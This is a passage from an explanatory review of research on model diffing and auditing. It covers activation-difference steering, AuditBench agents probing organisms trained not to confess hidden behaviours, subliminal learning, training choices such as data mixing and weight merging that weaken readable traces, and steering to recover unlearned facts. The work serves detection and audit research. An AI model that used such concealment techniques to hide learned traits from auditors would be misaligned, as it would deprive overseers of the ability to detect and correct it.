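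In these tests, the documents chosen by SELECT were much more useful for training than random ones, but hardly closer to the real data. For the larger Llama model, the embedding distance to the real texts was 1.329 for the selected documents and 1.331 for random ones, and vocabulary overlap was 85 percent for both. SELECT had found a substitute for the training data rather than recovering its content.

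SELECT chooses documents from a pool, so it can return a training document word for word if the pool contains it. Morris and colleagues mixed real training data into the pool and found that results improved as its share rose from 10 to about 90 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because random selection would improve too, since about 90 percent of a random sample would be real training data if 90 percent of the pool were. A better measure would compare the share of real documents among those selected with their share of the pool.

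For the cake model, the generated documents would be in the pool only if someone had published them. Otherwise, SELECT could choose only from other existing texts, perhaps ordinary recipes. These could reveal the topic but give the normal oven temperature, so an auditor should not infer details of the finetuning data from them.

### Tests against simpler methods

The chat-only agent in the main study is a fairly weak baseline. It could only send single chat messages, and other methods that need no access to activations do much better on some organisms. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested 13 sets of tools on organisms built from Llama 3.3 70B. Half of the organisms had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and half from example conversations. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and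 a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58 percent with the best tool. This tool used a helper model to write many different openings, which the organism continued as plain text without the chat format. With it, the agent succeeded in 83 to 87 percent of runs on organisms trained with synthetic documents, depending on how the researchers had trained the models not to confess. This is probably because finetuning on documents teaches a model to write such documents, and the chat format hides this. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the tool did no better than chat.

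Tools that read or change activations helped less. They raised success from 40 to 47 percent on average on the document-trained organisms with the weaker training against confession, and made almost no difference on the conversation-trained ones. Steering with an honesty vector reduced overall success to 22 percent. But Sheshadri and colleagues made their steering vectors from contrasting prompts rather than from the difference between two models, so these results don't directly apply to ADL. They do suggest that an agent with helper-written openings would be a harder comparison for ADL on the 20 synthetic-document organisms.

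Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. Agents underused some tools, mistook noise for evidence or failed to draw the right conclusion. An agent's score therefore depends on both the tool and the agent's skill at using it, which is another reason to check steered text directly for facts.

Some more elaborate methods use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large learned list, or a crosscoder, which does this for two models at once. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a crosscoder that reserves some features for differences between the models. It found features relevant to the finetuning in all 10 narrowly finetuned organisms tested, while three earlier crosscoder variants did so in 6, 5 and 4. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), however, a simpler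 baseline built on a language model performed about as well as an SAE-based method. The baseline typically found more abstract differences in behaviour, which would be less useful for recovering individual facts.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) translates activation differences into sentences. In a natural language autoencoder, one network describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. The researchers took autoencoders trained on ordinary activations and applied them to the activation differences between models that hide a secret word and their original models. For most of the secret-word models, the descriptions included the word itself, which is a more specific fact about the finetuning than its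 general topic. On the harmful-advice models, the method beat a chat-only baseline but not the best model-comparison methods.

The methods differ in what they need and in the most specific content that the published tests show them recovering:

| Method | Access needed | Content recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Lens and Patchscope | Weights of both models | Topic |
| Steering with the activation difference | Weights of both models | Topic and format; facts only in an agent's description based on several kinds of evidence |
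| Model diff amplification | Next-token scores from both models | Rare behaviours and one short trained phrase |
| SELECT | Weights of both models, details of the training and a pool of text | Substitute training data; original documents only if the pool contains them |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations of both models and an autoencoder for the original | A secret word |
| Plain-text completion with a helper model | The finetuned model, with control over the raw prompt | Behaviours described in the training documents |

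Plain-text completion is the only one of these methods that doesn't require the original model. An auditor who suspects finetuning on documents could try it first, then check whether steering produces text on the same topic. If either method suggests a particular claim, the auditor can also easily ask both models about it in ordinary chat. Different answers would show that finetuning changed the model's answers about the claim, but not that the data contained the claim in those words.

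## What a successful recovery shows about stored information

When a steered model writes about cakes, some information from its finetuning must have survived, but the text alone does not show where it is stored. It could be in the activation difference, or it could be in the finetuned weights, with the steering vector only bringing it out. If the vector itself contained a fact such as the claim about 450°F, someone could recover it by adding the vector to a model that never trained on the documents. Otherwise, they would also need the finetuned model.

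### Why the shift appears on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues explain the shift by what the training texts have in common. Every document in the cake set is about baking cakes, so the model predicts all of them better if its activations always lean towards cake baking. A constant shift in that direction lowers the loss on the whole training set. (The loss is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so better predictions mean a lower loss.)

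Suppose the next word after a common opening phrase is "cake" in 5 percent of the training documents, and the original model gives it a probability of 0.1 percent. Raising that probability to 5 percent lowers the loss by log 50, or about 3.9, each time the word occurs there.

The model could instead learn to lean towards cakes only when a text is about cakes. But every training text is about cakes, so this would lower the training loss no further than leaning towards them all the time. Training on a page about football would penalise the constant shift, but the finetuning data contain no such page, so the shift is still present on football pages after training. Minder and colleagues consider this a form of overfitting. They think it is probably also connected to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier abilities while learning something new.

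The explanation would also fit the finding that the first few tokens of a text are so informative. At the start of a training document, the model has almost no context to infer the topic from, so a constant bias toward cake-related text should improve its predictions most there. Minder and colleagues do not test this, and they write that the mechanisms behind the shift remain unclear.

### Removing the shift

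If this explanation is correct, removing the shift should raise the loss on the finetuning data, where the shift improves the model's predictions, and lower it on ordinary web text, where the shift makes them worse.

To test them, Minder and colleagues run both models on the same text. At every token position, they replace the part of the finetuned model's activation that lies along the average difference δ̄ with the original model's value:

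h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_finetuned, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. The later layers then compute with h̃. Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see what the replacement does:

h̃ = h_finetuned − P (h_finetuned − h_original)

The replacement undoes the part of the finetuning change that lies along δ̄ and leaves the rest intact. In the earlier toy example, the average difference δ̄ is (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). If the original activation at some position is (10, 10, 10, 10) and the finetuned one is (10.3, 9.6, 10.2, 10), the replacement gives (10, 10, 10.2, 10). The first two entries return to their original values, while the third keeps its change from finetuning.

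The effect is the change in loss:

Δ = loss with the replacement − loss without it

A positive Δ means that the shift helped the model predict the text. The table shows the direction of the effect, averaged over three sets of synthetic documents.

| Model | Loss on finetuning documents | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Rises | Falls |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Rises | Falls |
| Gemma 3 1B | Rises | Rises slightly, about as much as in the baseline |

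The baseline repeats the replacement along the 64 differences between randomly chosen activations of the original model. These replacements generally had effects close to zero, so replacing part of an activation does little harm by itself.

In Gemma, even the baseline replacements raised the loss noticeably. Minder and colleagues attribute this to how far finetuning moved Gemma's activations from the original model's. If the two models represent text quite differently, inserting the original model's value along any direction disrupts the computation. This disruption would hide any benefit from removing the shift on web text. On the finetuning documents, the effect in Gemma was much larger than the baseline, so the first prediction holds for all three models and the second for two.

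Random directions are a weaker baseline than they look. A replacement changes an activation only as much as the two models differ along the chosen direction, and δ̄ is by construction a direction along which they differ a lot. In the toy example, a replacement along (0, 0, 0, 1) would change nothing, because the last entry is 10 in both models. The random directions may have had small effects because the replacements barely changed the activations. A stricter baseline would use other directions along which finetuning moved the activations equally far. Still, the size of the change alone is unlikely to explain the results for Qwen and Llama, since a larger disruption should raise the loss on both kinds of text.

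Consistent with this explanation, the effect on the finetuning documents was about half as large when Minder and colleagues repeated the test on models trained on a mixture of those documents and web text.

None of this shows that the shift contains facts. The loss is averaged over all tokens, and few of them belong to the seven cake claims, so the shift could lower the loss just by making baking vocabulary and the style of a technical document more likely. To find out whether the shift also helps predict the claims, one could measure the probability of *450* after "preheat the oven to", with and without the replacement.

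### What fits in the vector

The 40,000 cake documents contain about 20 million tokens. The steering vector has one number for each of the residual stream's 2,048 dimensions, which at 16 bits per number makes 32,768 bits. Even if the documents were so repetitive that each token added only one bit of information, they would contain about 600 times as much as the vector could hold, so the vector cannot contain the documents.

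The weights can hold much more information than the vector. If LoRA with r = 16 adapted four 2,048 × 2,048 matrices in each of 28 layers, it would train about 7.3 million numbers, or 3,584 for every number in the vector.

However, the vector has enough capacity to contain the claims. The list of seven cake claims is about 120 words long, or perhaps 170 tokens. At 18 bits per token, that is about 3,000 bits, less than a tenth of what the vector could hold.

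It seems more likely that the vector selects the topic and the weights supply the details. This is an inference that the experiments so far do not establish, but there are two reasons to expect it. First, during finetuning, a shift towards baking helps the model predict many tokens in every document, but one towards *450* helps only where a document gives the oven temperature and hurts slightly everywhere else. The specific claims should therefore contribute little to a shift that is the same on all texts. Second, the vector is the same at every token, so something else has to determine where *450* belongs and where a quarter of a cup does. The weights can do this because they process the text written so far.

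On this account, steering would recover facts by getting the finetuned model to start writing about cakes. The model would then continue the text as it learned to continue such documents. Asking the model for a technical guide to cake baking might work just as well, but an auditor would have to know the topic first.

### When finetuning amounts to a vector

Some research on LoRA suggests, by contrast, that finetuning can teach a model little more than a vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies models that use what they learned in finetuning to answer questions unlike any in the finetuning data. One task replaces a city's name with a code such as "City 12345" and trains the model on the city's distance and direction from other cities, then tests whether the model can name the city and answer other questions about it.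 Another task trains the model to choose the riskier of two options, without labeling either as risky, then tests whether the model describes itself as risk-seeking.

The researchers trained LoRA on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B, which often worked as well as training it on all layers. They then looked at the vector that LoRA added to the activations at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For almost every pair of tokens, the absolute value of the cosine similarity between their vectors was close to 1. LoRA was therefore using practically a single direction in both texts, although its rank of 64 allowed up to 64 independent directions.

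Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, without LoRA. On the city task, the risk task and a third task about mathematical functions, these vectors did at least as well as LoRA. If finetuning on synthetic documents worked the same way, adding the right vector to the original model would reproduce nearly everything it learned from finetuning, including the documents' claims.

That conclusion probably doesn't carry over to the cake model. In the city task, the finetuning data contain only distances and directions, so the model answers other questions about the city from what it knew before finetuning, and the vector only has to identify the city. Wang and colleagues propose a more general version of this explanation, in which the original model already represents the concept and the vector steers the model towards it. This supports the idea that a vector selects information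 already stored in the weights. But the false cake claims cannot come from the original weights, so either the vector contains them or finetuning changed the weights in ways that no single vector captures.

The evidence for a constant vector also has gaps:

- The absolute value hides the sign. If LoRA added v at half of the tokens and −v at the other half, every pair would have an absolute cosine of 1, but the average would be zero.
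- When Wang and colleagues took the vector from the LoRA changes instead of training it directly, it still worked to some extent, but the results varied more and generalised less well. This is the closer comparison for the activation difference, which also comes from a finetuned model.
- Training the vector again from a different random start gave vectors with low similarity to each other. Finding a direction that works therefore does not mean that finetuning stored the information there.

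A constant vector can have effects that depend on the text, which weakens the second reason for thinking that the weights supply the details. In a fourth task, the model had to choose riskily only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers added the same vector at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present, and the model performed almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, so it has an effect only if the trigger is among them. In principle, a cake vector could favour *450* after a mention of the oven and something else after "vanilla". But neither the vector nor LoRA did well when the model was tested on reporting that it had a trigger, so this task shows only limited generalisation.

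*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives a more general reason not to equate the two. Part of a transformer layer computes x + W₂F(x), where x is the incoming activation and F(x) is an intermediate result. Finetuning W₂ changes the second term and leaves x as it is:

x + (W₂ + δW) F(x)

Steering after this step acts on the sum, so it cannot treat the two terms separately. The paper concludes that steering and finetuning can express different functions, even if the steering change can depend on the activation. A constant vector is more restricted because it makes the same change to every activation. In the paper's experiments, training both together beat the best results of either alone.

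### Steering the original model

The direct test is to add the cake vector to the original model and count the claims in its output. The table shows what each account predicts for the oven temperature.

| Model | Condition | If the vector selects only the topic | If the vector also contains the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Asked for a cake guide, no steering | Mostly 350°F | Mostly 350°F |
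| Original | Unrelated request, steered | Cakes, mostly 350°F | Cakes, often 450°F |
| Finetuned | Asked for a cake guide, no steering | Often 450°F | Often 450°F |
| Finetuned | Unrelated request, steered | Cakes, often 450°F | Cakes, often 450°F |

Only the second row distinguishes between the accounts, but the others are needed to interpret it. The first row shows how often the original model states each claim, which may be more than never for the claim about adding boiling water. The third shows whether the finetuned model learned the claims at all. If it gives 350°F even when asked for a cake guide, its steered output is unlikely to contain 450°F.

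The documents about the ALS drug would make a better test than the ones about cakes, because their claims are easier to recognise. They include a 12–0 committee vote and a 6.2-month gain in median survival. When writing about a drug approval, the original model could easily produce a vote or a survival figure, but it would seldom produce both of these numbers by chance.

The original model needs its own search for the steering strength, since it may become incoherent at a different strength. Adding the average difference without rescaling would also be useful, because it would give the original model only the average shift that finetuning produced at that layer. At full strength, the vector is many times longer, and the model may respond in ways that have little to do with finetuning.

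If the steered original model writes about cakes but gives ordinary temperatures, that would support the idea that the vector supplies the topic and the finetuned weights supply the specific claims. If it doesn't write about cakes at all, the result is harder to interpret. Finetuning may have made the later layers respond more strongly to the vector, in which case even the topic depends partly on the finetuned weights. Results might also differ between claims. If nearly all the documents mention the hot oven and few mention olive oil, the oven claim is more likely to show up in the average shift.

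In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered original models with average activation differences taken from finetuned ones, and the steered models misbehaved in areas unrelated to the finetuning. But the researchers measured general misbehaviour and how much of the finetuning topic carried over, not whether facts did. They also computed the differences on requests from the finetuning task rather than on unrelated text.

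A second test would apply the projection from the loss experiment to the finetuned model, replacing its activations along δ̄ with the original model's values while it answers a question about oven temperature. If the model still answers 450°F, it does not need the shift along δ̄ to state the claim. If it goes back to 350°F, the shift is necessary, though it might not be sufficient to produce the claim in another model.

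### The cat model

The idea that steering recovers training data is hardest to defend for the model with a preference for cats, because that model trained only on lists of numbers. When Minder and colleagues asked the steered model for the joke about the barista, its answer began "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". The answer shows the preference for cats but contains none of the training text.

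The AI agent that examined this model described the finetuning as aimed at "cat- and pet-centered content". The training texts contained no such content, but the agent still received the top grade of 5 because the grading scheme for this model requires only identifying the trait.

The shared-content explanation does not seem to cover this model, since its training texts share no content about cats. Research from 2026 suggests how to extend the explanation. In these experiments, the researchers often use steering to give the model that generates the data (the teacher) its trait, so they know exactly which vector was applied when it wrote the data for the second model (the student).

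*Subliminal Steering* (2026) compares the teacher's steering vector with the student's average activation shift over a set of prompts, a measure similar to ADL's average activation difference. In four models, the vector and the shift pointed in broadly the same direction. When the researchers subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it, the student's shift generally reversed.

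*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that students always learned the teacher's vector, even when their answers did not show the trait. The researchers checked the match against vectors for other traits and random vectors. For every trait, training also lowered the student's loss on sequences from the steered teacher. A shift towards cats can thus lower the loss on every training text, even if none mentions a cat. In all of these texts, the teacher's internal state slightly affected the numbers it chose.

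It is less clear how well this applies when the teacher gets its preference from a prompt, such as an instruction saying that it loves cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* treats ordinary subliminal learning as a special case of learning a vector. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) partly disagrees. It also finds that students of steered teachers closely imitate the teacher's vector, but when the researchers trained only a steering vector on data from a prompted teacher, the vector did not reliably pass on the trait. They conclude that a steering vector for the hidden concept cannot explain every case of out-of-context reasoning. In their experiments, the data also reflected whether the teacher's preference came from a prompt or a vector and, for a vector, the layer where they added it.

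The two findings may be compatible. Finetuning on a prompted teacher's data could change a student in many ways that depend on the text, and also leave an average shift towards cats. Steering with that average shift would make the student write about cats, as it did for Minder and colleagues, even if training only a constant vector on the numbers could not have produced the preference.

An auditor who finds that a steered model keeps writing about some subject therefore has at least two possible explanations. The finetuning data may be about that subject, or they may be unrelated text generated by another model that was biased towards it. The second is realistic because developers often train models on other models' output. If the auditor has candidate data of both kinds, comparing the original and finetuned models' losses on each could help. For example, if the finetuning data were number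 lists generated by a model biased towards cats, finetuning should have lowered the loss on similar lists far more than on stories about cats. Without candidate data, the auditor cannot tell from the steered text which explanation is right.

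## Training conditions under which recovery weakens

If the shift towards cakes arises because every training text is about cakes, adding texts on other topics should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B by keeping all 40,000 synthetic documents and mixing in up to 80,000 web pages, at ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2.

### Mixing in web text

Even at 1:0.1, or 4,000 web pages, the traces were much weaker in both the steered text and the token lists. In Llama they fell to baseline level. In Qwen and Gemma they declined steadily as the share of web text rose, although Qwen's token lists always kept some relevant tokens. At 1:2, steered answers from all three models were hardly closer to the finetuning data than unsteered ones. At 1:1, the AI agent's average grade was 2 or lower in every setting, which means it typically identified the rough topic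 at best.

It is unclear how many document sets these results cover. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes them in its text as averages over three sets (cakes, the Kansas vote and the ALS drug), but the figure caption says all five.

Part of the fall in similarity may also come from how it is measured. The finetuning data's similarity to themselves falls as the ratio rises, which suggests that the reference texts include the added web pages. If the steered answers were compared with the same mixture, their scores would fall even if the answers stayed the same. For example, if a steered answer has a similarity of 0.80 to cake documents and 0.20 to web pages, and an unsteered one has 0.30 and 0.25, the gap between them is 0.50 without mixing. At a ratio of 1:2, the average similarities are 0.40 and 0.27, so the gap is 0.13. At 1:0.1 the gap would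 still be 0.45, so this effect cannot explain the sharp early drop. The token lists and the agent's grades don't have this problem, and they show the same decline.

### Why a few web pages matter so much

A simple calculation suggests that mixing did more than shrink the shift. Suppose a constant shift of size s changes the loss on a cake document by −gs + ks²/2, where g measures the benefit of leaning towards cakes and k the cost of distorting the activations. On a web page there is no benefit, so the change is ks²/2. If a share f of the training texts are cake documents, the average change is

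−fgs + ks²/2

The best shift is s = fg/k, which is proportional to f, the finetuning data's share of the training mix. When finetuning data and other data are mixed at 1:0.1, f is 91 percent, so the shift should shrink by only 9 percent. At 1:2, it should shrink to a third of its original size. Steering rescales the vector, so a shorter shift in the same direction would work as well as before.

More likely, the web pages changed what the model learned. Training on them penalises a constant shift, so the model does better if it favours cakes only in texts about cakes, and 4,000 pages may be enough to teach it the difference. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because the steering vectors come from the first five tokens, where the model has too little context to distinguish a baking document from a web page. At 1:0.1, it should still assign a 91 percent probability to a baking document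 there.

### The cost in learning

Mixing can also make the model learn the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues measured this with the False Fact Alignment (FFA) score, which is the average of three measures:

- how often the model picks the false answer in a question with one true and one false option;
- how often its answers to open questions agree with the false claim, according to a language model that acts as judge;
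- how often it considers the false version more likely after reading descriptions of both.

A model with results of 90, 70 and 50 percent would have an FFA score of 70 percent. Guessing alone gives about 50 percent on the first measure, so the baseline score is above zero.

FFA fell with mixing in all three models, most clearly in Llama, whose traces had also faded fastest. Llama's traces may therefore be weaker because the model learned less, leaving less to recover, rather than because the same knowledge became harder to detect. FFA fell much less in Qwen and Gemma, so weaker learning probably explains less of the change in their traces.

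Reducing the number of synthetic documents has the same drawback. When Minder and colleagues tried this with Qwen3 1.7B on the cake and Kansas sets, both the traces and the FFA score fell. These models could help separate the two explanations if a mixed model were compared with an unmixed model that trained on fewer documents and has the same FFA score. If the mixed model still had the weaker trace, mixing would be making learned content harder to detect. The published results don't include this comparison.

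FFA is an imperfect measure of what the model has stored. The researchers discard ambiguous answers to the open questions, so if 90 of 100 answers were ambiguous, eight agreed with the false claim and two agreed with the true one, the model would score 80 percent on those questions. FFA also measures belief rather than memory for wording. A low score does not rule out verbatim recovery, because a model might complete a training sentence about frozen butter word for word and still answer that the advice is wrong.

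### What remains after mixing

Steering can fail even when the shift still affects the model's predictions. In Minder and colleagues' 1:2 mixtures, removing the shift had about half its usual effect on the loss for the synthetic documents, but steering with it barely made the generated text more like them.

Some of the remaining effect may be general disruption. The mixed models trained for three times as many steps, so their activations had probably moved further from the original model's, and inserting the original values would then do more damage. If so, the part of the effect that comes from the finetuning documents is less than half. Removing the shift also slightly raised the mixed models' loss on web text, whereas it had lowered the loss in the unmixed Qwen and Llama models. The researchers think this is because the shift now partly reflects the web pages in the training data.

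### Full finetuning and blocked directions

The researchers compared full finetuning with LoRA in the three small models, using three document sets, and found that full finetuning left slightly stronger traces. In Gemma 3 1B, the fully finetuned model's average activations decoded to words about the training topic even without subtracting the original model's activations. An auditor might therefore be able to learn such a model's training topic without having the original.

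One can also try to prevent the shift directly. Concept ablation finetuning removes chosen directions from the activations during training. If the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span those directions, the model trains with

h′ = h − QQᵀh

On every forward pass during finetuning, Minder and colleagues removed from the middle layer the five directions spanned by the average activation differences at the first five positions. The traces weakened modestly but remained substantial, and the agent's grades showed an improvement in only one of three models. Perhaps training introduced the same bias along other directions, or in later layers, where nothing blocked it. The method also requires finetuning the model in the ordinary way first, to measure the average differences.

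### Harmful-advice models mixed with chat data

Minder and colleagues retrained the harmful-advice models with and without unrelated conversations from a public chat dataset. Adding the conversations weakened the traces, but the behaviour persisted, and the agent with activation evidence still got better grades than the best chat-only agent.

The researchers measured misalignment by counting how many of a model's coherent answers received a low alignment score. The subject of the advice affected misalignment far more than mixing ordinary chat into the training data did. Models finetuned on financial advice were the most misaligned and those finetuned on medical advice the least, with or without the chat. Mixing in chat slightly reduced misalignment for some subjects but did not remove it.

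Compared with the Llama result, this is better evidence that a trace can weaken while the training keeps its effect. A faint trace therefore gives an auditor no reason to assume that the model behaves well.

### Chat training and image models

Developers usually train chat models on varied data. Minder and colleagues tested whether such training leaves traces by comparing the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steered text and token lists showed no clear difference from the baselines. The one exception was a position in Qwen where seven tokens counted as relevant. All were Chinese phrases such as "on this basis" and "under the condition", and it is hard to say whether they reflect the chat data.

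The researchers used a public chat dataset as a stand-in because the developers' actual chat data were not available, so they could have missed a trace of something specific to Qwen's data. The steering test also has little room to show an effect, because a chat model's unsteered answers already look like chat data. Even a vector that perfectly captured chat training might not increase the resemblance. The negative result is good evidence that chat training leaves no obvious topic, but weaker evidence that it leaves no readable trace at all.

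Three models that other researchers had adapted to specialised images fall between these cases. Each started from Qwen2.5 VL 3B, which processes both images and text, and was trained to answer questions about biomedical images, food, or satellite and aerial images. Their training texts resembled each other less than the cake documents did. The token lists showed almost no trace of the training data, and steering showed a small one.

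The agent could still make some use of the activation evidence. With this evidence and no questions, it clearly did better than a chat-only agent with 50 questions. When it could also ask five questions, it lost most of this advantage. It often had the right idea at first and then got sidetracked, for example by describing imaginary images to models it could only send text. A simpler request, "Tell me about this image" with no image attached, would have worked. When the researchers tried it, the original model usually refused, while the finetuned model often described the kind of image it had trained on.

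### Are narrow organisms realistic?

These results underlie Minder and colleagues' warning that narrow model organisms may be unrealistic test cases for studying broader training. They also point out that the narrow traces stayed detectable when they subtracted the pretrained model instead of the chat model, and write that these traces "completely overpower" those of chat training. That wording is stronger than the evidence, because chat training on its own left hardly any readable trace to overpower. The narrow training also came last, and the most recent training might dominate regardless of its content. Finetuning on cakes first and on varied chat afterwards would separate the effect of narrowness from the effect of order.

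How much the criticism matters depends on what the model organism is meant to represent. The cake model is a fair stand-in for a model that a company finetunes only on its own insurance manuals, since that training is also narrow, but a poor one for a model that acquired a flaw during broad training. Sheshadri and colleagues also argue that organisms that freely confess are poor approximations of concealed misalignment, so they trained theirs not to confess.

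Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model organism still learns its intended property. Research from 2026 tests that advice and some alternatives.

### Organisms with the same behaviour but different training

A model organism may be less readable because it learned less. To address this, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave models one of three harmless quirks: treating false facts about cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes whenever the topic is food, or mentioning submarines whenever the topic is the military. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the organisms showed it about equally often. On held-out prompts, nearly all the organisms showed their quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the reference organism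 for that quirk. The cake organisms trained on synthetic documents showed theirs slightly less often.

Six of the seven methods finetune a finished chat model on example conversations, on synthetic documents, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The seventh method repeats the original DPO stage of OLMo 2's chat training but alters part of the data to fit the quirk, which imitates a model picking up a habit during ordinary training.

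The team tested activation-difference steering and three other interpretability methods on the organisms. For steering, a language model that didn't know the quirk read steered and unsteered answers and guessed what the organism had learned, and a judge rated the guess from 1 to 5. Quirks were much easier to identify in some organisms than in others, even though the organisms showed them about equally often. The integrated organisms, trained with the seventh method, were often among the hardest to read. Otherwise, no ranking of the training methods held across quirks, models and interpretability methods.

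Distillation reduced readability even more. In this setup, a student model trained on conversations written by an organism built from a different original model. The students were generally far less readable than their teachers, although the researchers steered only some of the students.

These results support the warning by Minder and colleagues and show that differences in learning cannot explain all the variation. Szablewski and colleagues computed the activation differences on chat data rather than web pages, so the results are not an exact replication. The ratings measure whether a guess fits the quirk, so they provide evidence about whether steering recovers the domain, but little evidence about whether it recovers individual facts or wording.

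### Less readable may mean damaged

Training can also damage an organism in ways that make it hard to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two cake organisms from the same suite that both showed their quirk 71 percent of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. Relevant tokens appeared more often in the Logit Lens results for the model that answered normally.

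Across 19 organisms from the suite, Logit Lens did better on those that had kept more of the original model's abilities. Its performance correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with the quality of chat answers. The 19 organisms share three quirks, so they are not independent, but a second suite showed a similar pattern. The researchers retrained 80 organisms from that suite, which follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. Logit Lens improved most on the organisms that regained the most knowledge and chat quality.

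Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data arbitrarily, which partly conflicts with the advice to mix in as much as possible. In the cake suite, model organisms trained on example conversations mixed with chat data gave worse chat answers, and their reasoning was easier to tell apart from the original model's. However, the suite's creators discovered after their experiments that the chat data contained many duplicates, which may have caused some of these problems.

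Instead, the researchers recommend DPO, followed by merging the organism's weights with the original model's:

W_merged = (1 − q) W_original + q W_finetuned

For LoRA, merging means computing with W + qBA, where q is between 0 and 1. Merging reportedly preserves a model's abilities and the naturalness of its outputs and activations better than mixing does, but it may be less effective against steering. If the weight change is small, multiplying it by q scales the activation difference by roughly q without changing its direction, and rescaling then restores the full length. Mixing changes what the model learns, so it can also change the direction.

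Wang and colleagues test whether a model organism is natural partly by measuring the share of relevant tokens in Patchscope's output for the average activation difference. If researchers discard organisms that fail this test, the Activation Difference Lens will do worse on the remaining ones because of how they were selected. Its poor results would be weak evidence of how it performs on real models.

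Models with undesirable properties that nobody implanted for research avoid this problem. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using Chinese models that censor certain topics. These models are realistic tests of whether a method can bring out knowledge that a model withholds. They are less useful for testing the recovery of finetuning data, because researchers don't have the developers' data to compare with the steered text.

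## Steering models that were trained to forget

Unlearning means training or editing a model so that it loses particular knowledge, for example because it is private, copyrighted or dangerous. Researchers who test an unlearned model usually know which answers it should no longer give, so they can check whether steering brings those answers back. *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a test.

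Their method uses only the unlearned model, whereas the Activation Difference Lens compares two models. The steering vector comes from contrasting prompts, and the questions are about the forgotten subject itself. Success means answering with a known fact, such as a character's name, rather than recovering verbatim text, and the style of the output doesn't matter.

### A vector for each question

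One of the questions is "Who is Harry Potter's best male friend?" The researchers make anonymised versions of it by putting other names in place of Harry Potter's. They use GPT-4 to suggest 5 to 25 replacements for each telling name, place or creature. The prompt also includes the beginning of an answer, so that the next token should be the first token of the correct keyword. The researchers record the activation at that point for the real question Q and for its N anonymised versions Q*₁, …, Q*_N. The steering vector at layer ℓ is

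s(ℓ) = a(ℓ, Q) − (1/N) Σₙ a(ℓ, Q*ₙ)

The subtraction removes what the versions have in common, such as asking about a friend, and leaves the effect of the real names. The researchers add the vector only while the model generates the first token of its answer, because that is where they measured the activations and earlier research found that the first token strongly influences the rest.

Since they steer at the point where they measured, the formula simplifies. If a is the activation on the real question, ā the average over the anonymised versions and c the steering strength, then

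h′ = a + c(a − ā) = ā + (1 + c)(a − ā)

In the Harry Potter experiment c was 2, so steering tripled the difference made by the real names. Goodfire's logit amplification is similar, but it compares two models instead of two prompts. Both activations come from the unlearned model, so the vector can only amplify whatever effect the names still have after unlearning, and can't supply an answer that only the original model could give.

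### Scoring by word frequency

For each question, the model writes 2,000 short answers at the high temperature of 2. With so many attempts, the right answer may turn up by luck, and someone who doesn't already know it couldn't pick it out. Seyitoğlu and colleagues therefore test whether the correct answer is the most common one.

They count how often each word appears in the answers, leaving out very common words such as "the". They score each answer by the count for its most frequent word. They then use these scores to compute the AUC (area under the ROC curve) for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

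Suppose 300 of the 2,000 answers contain "Ron" and no other word appears in more than 100. Every correct answer then outscores every incorrect one, and the AUC is 1, although only 15 percent of the answers are correct. If a wrong name appeared in 500 answers, the AUC would fall even if "Ron" still appeared in 300. The AUC measures how reliably correct answers outscore incorrect ones, so an AUC of 0.92 does not mean that 92 percent of answers were correct.

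### Three kinds of forgotten material

The researchers tried the method on three models, each of which had lost its knowledge in a different way.

| Forgotten material | Model | How it was removed | Questions | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Harry Potter franchise | Llama 2 Chat 7B | Finetuning on altered text | 62 | Correct answers became more frequent for many questions |
| Two fictitious authors | Phi-1.5 | Code published with TOFU, an unlearning benchmark | 40 | Correct answers became rarer or stayed as frequent for almost all questions |
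| Single facts, such as a person's native language | GPT-2 XL | ROME, which edits the weights to replace one fact with another | 20 | The false answer became less likely, but the true one did not return |

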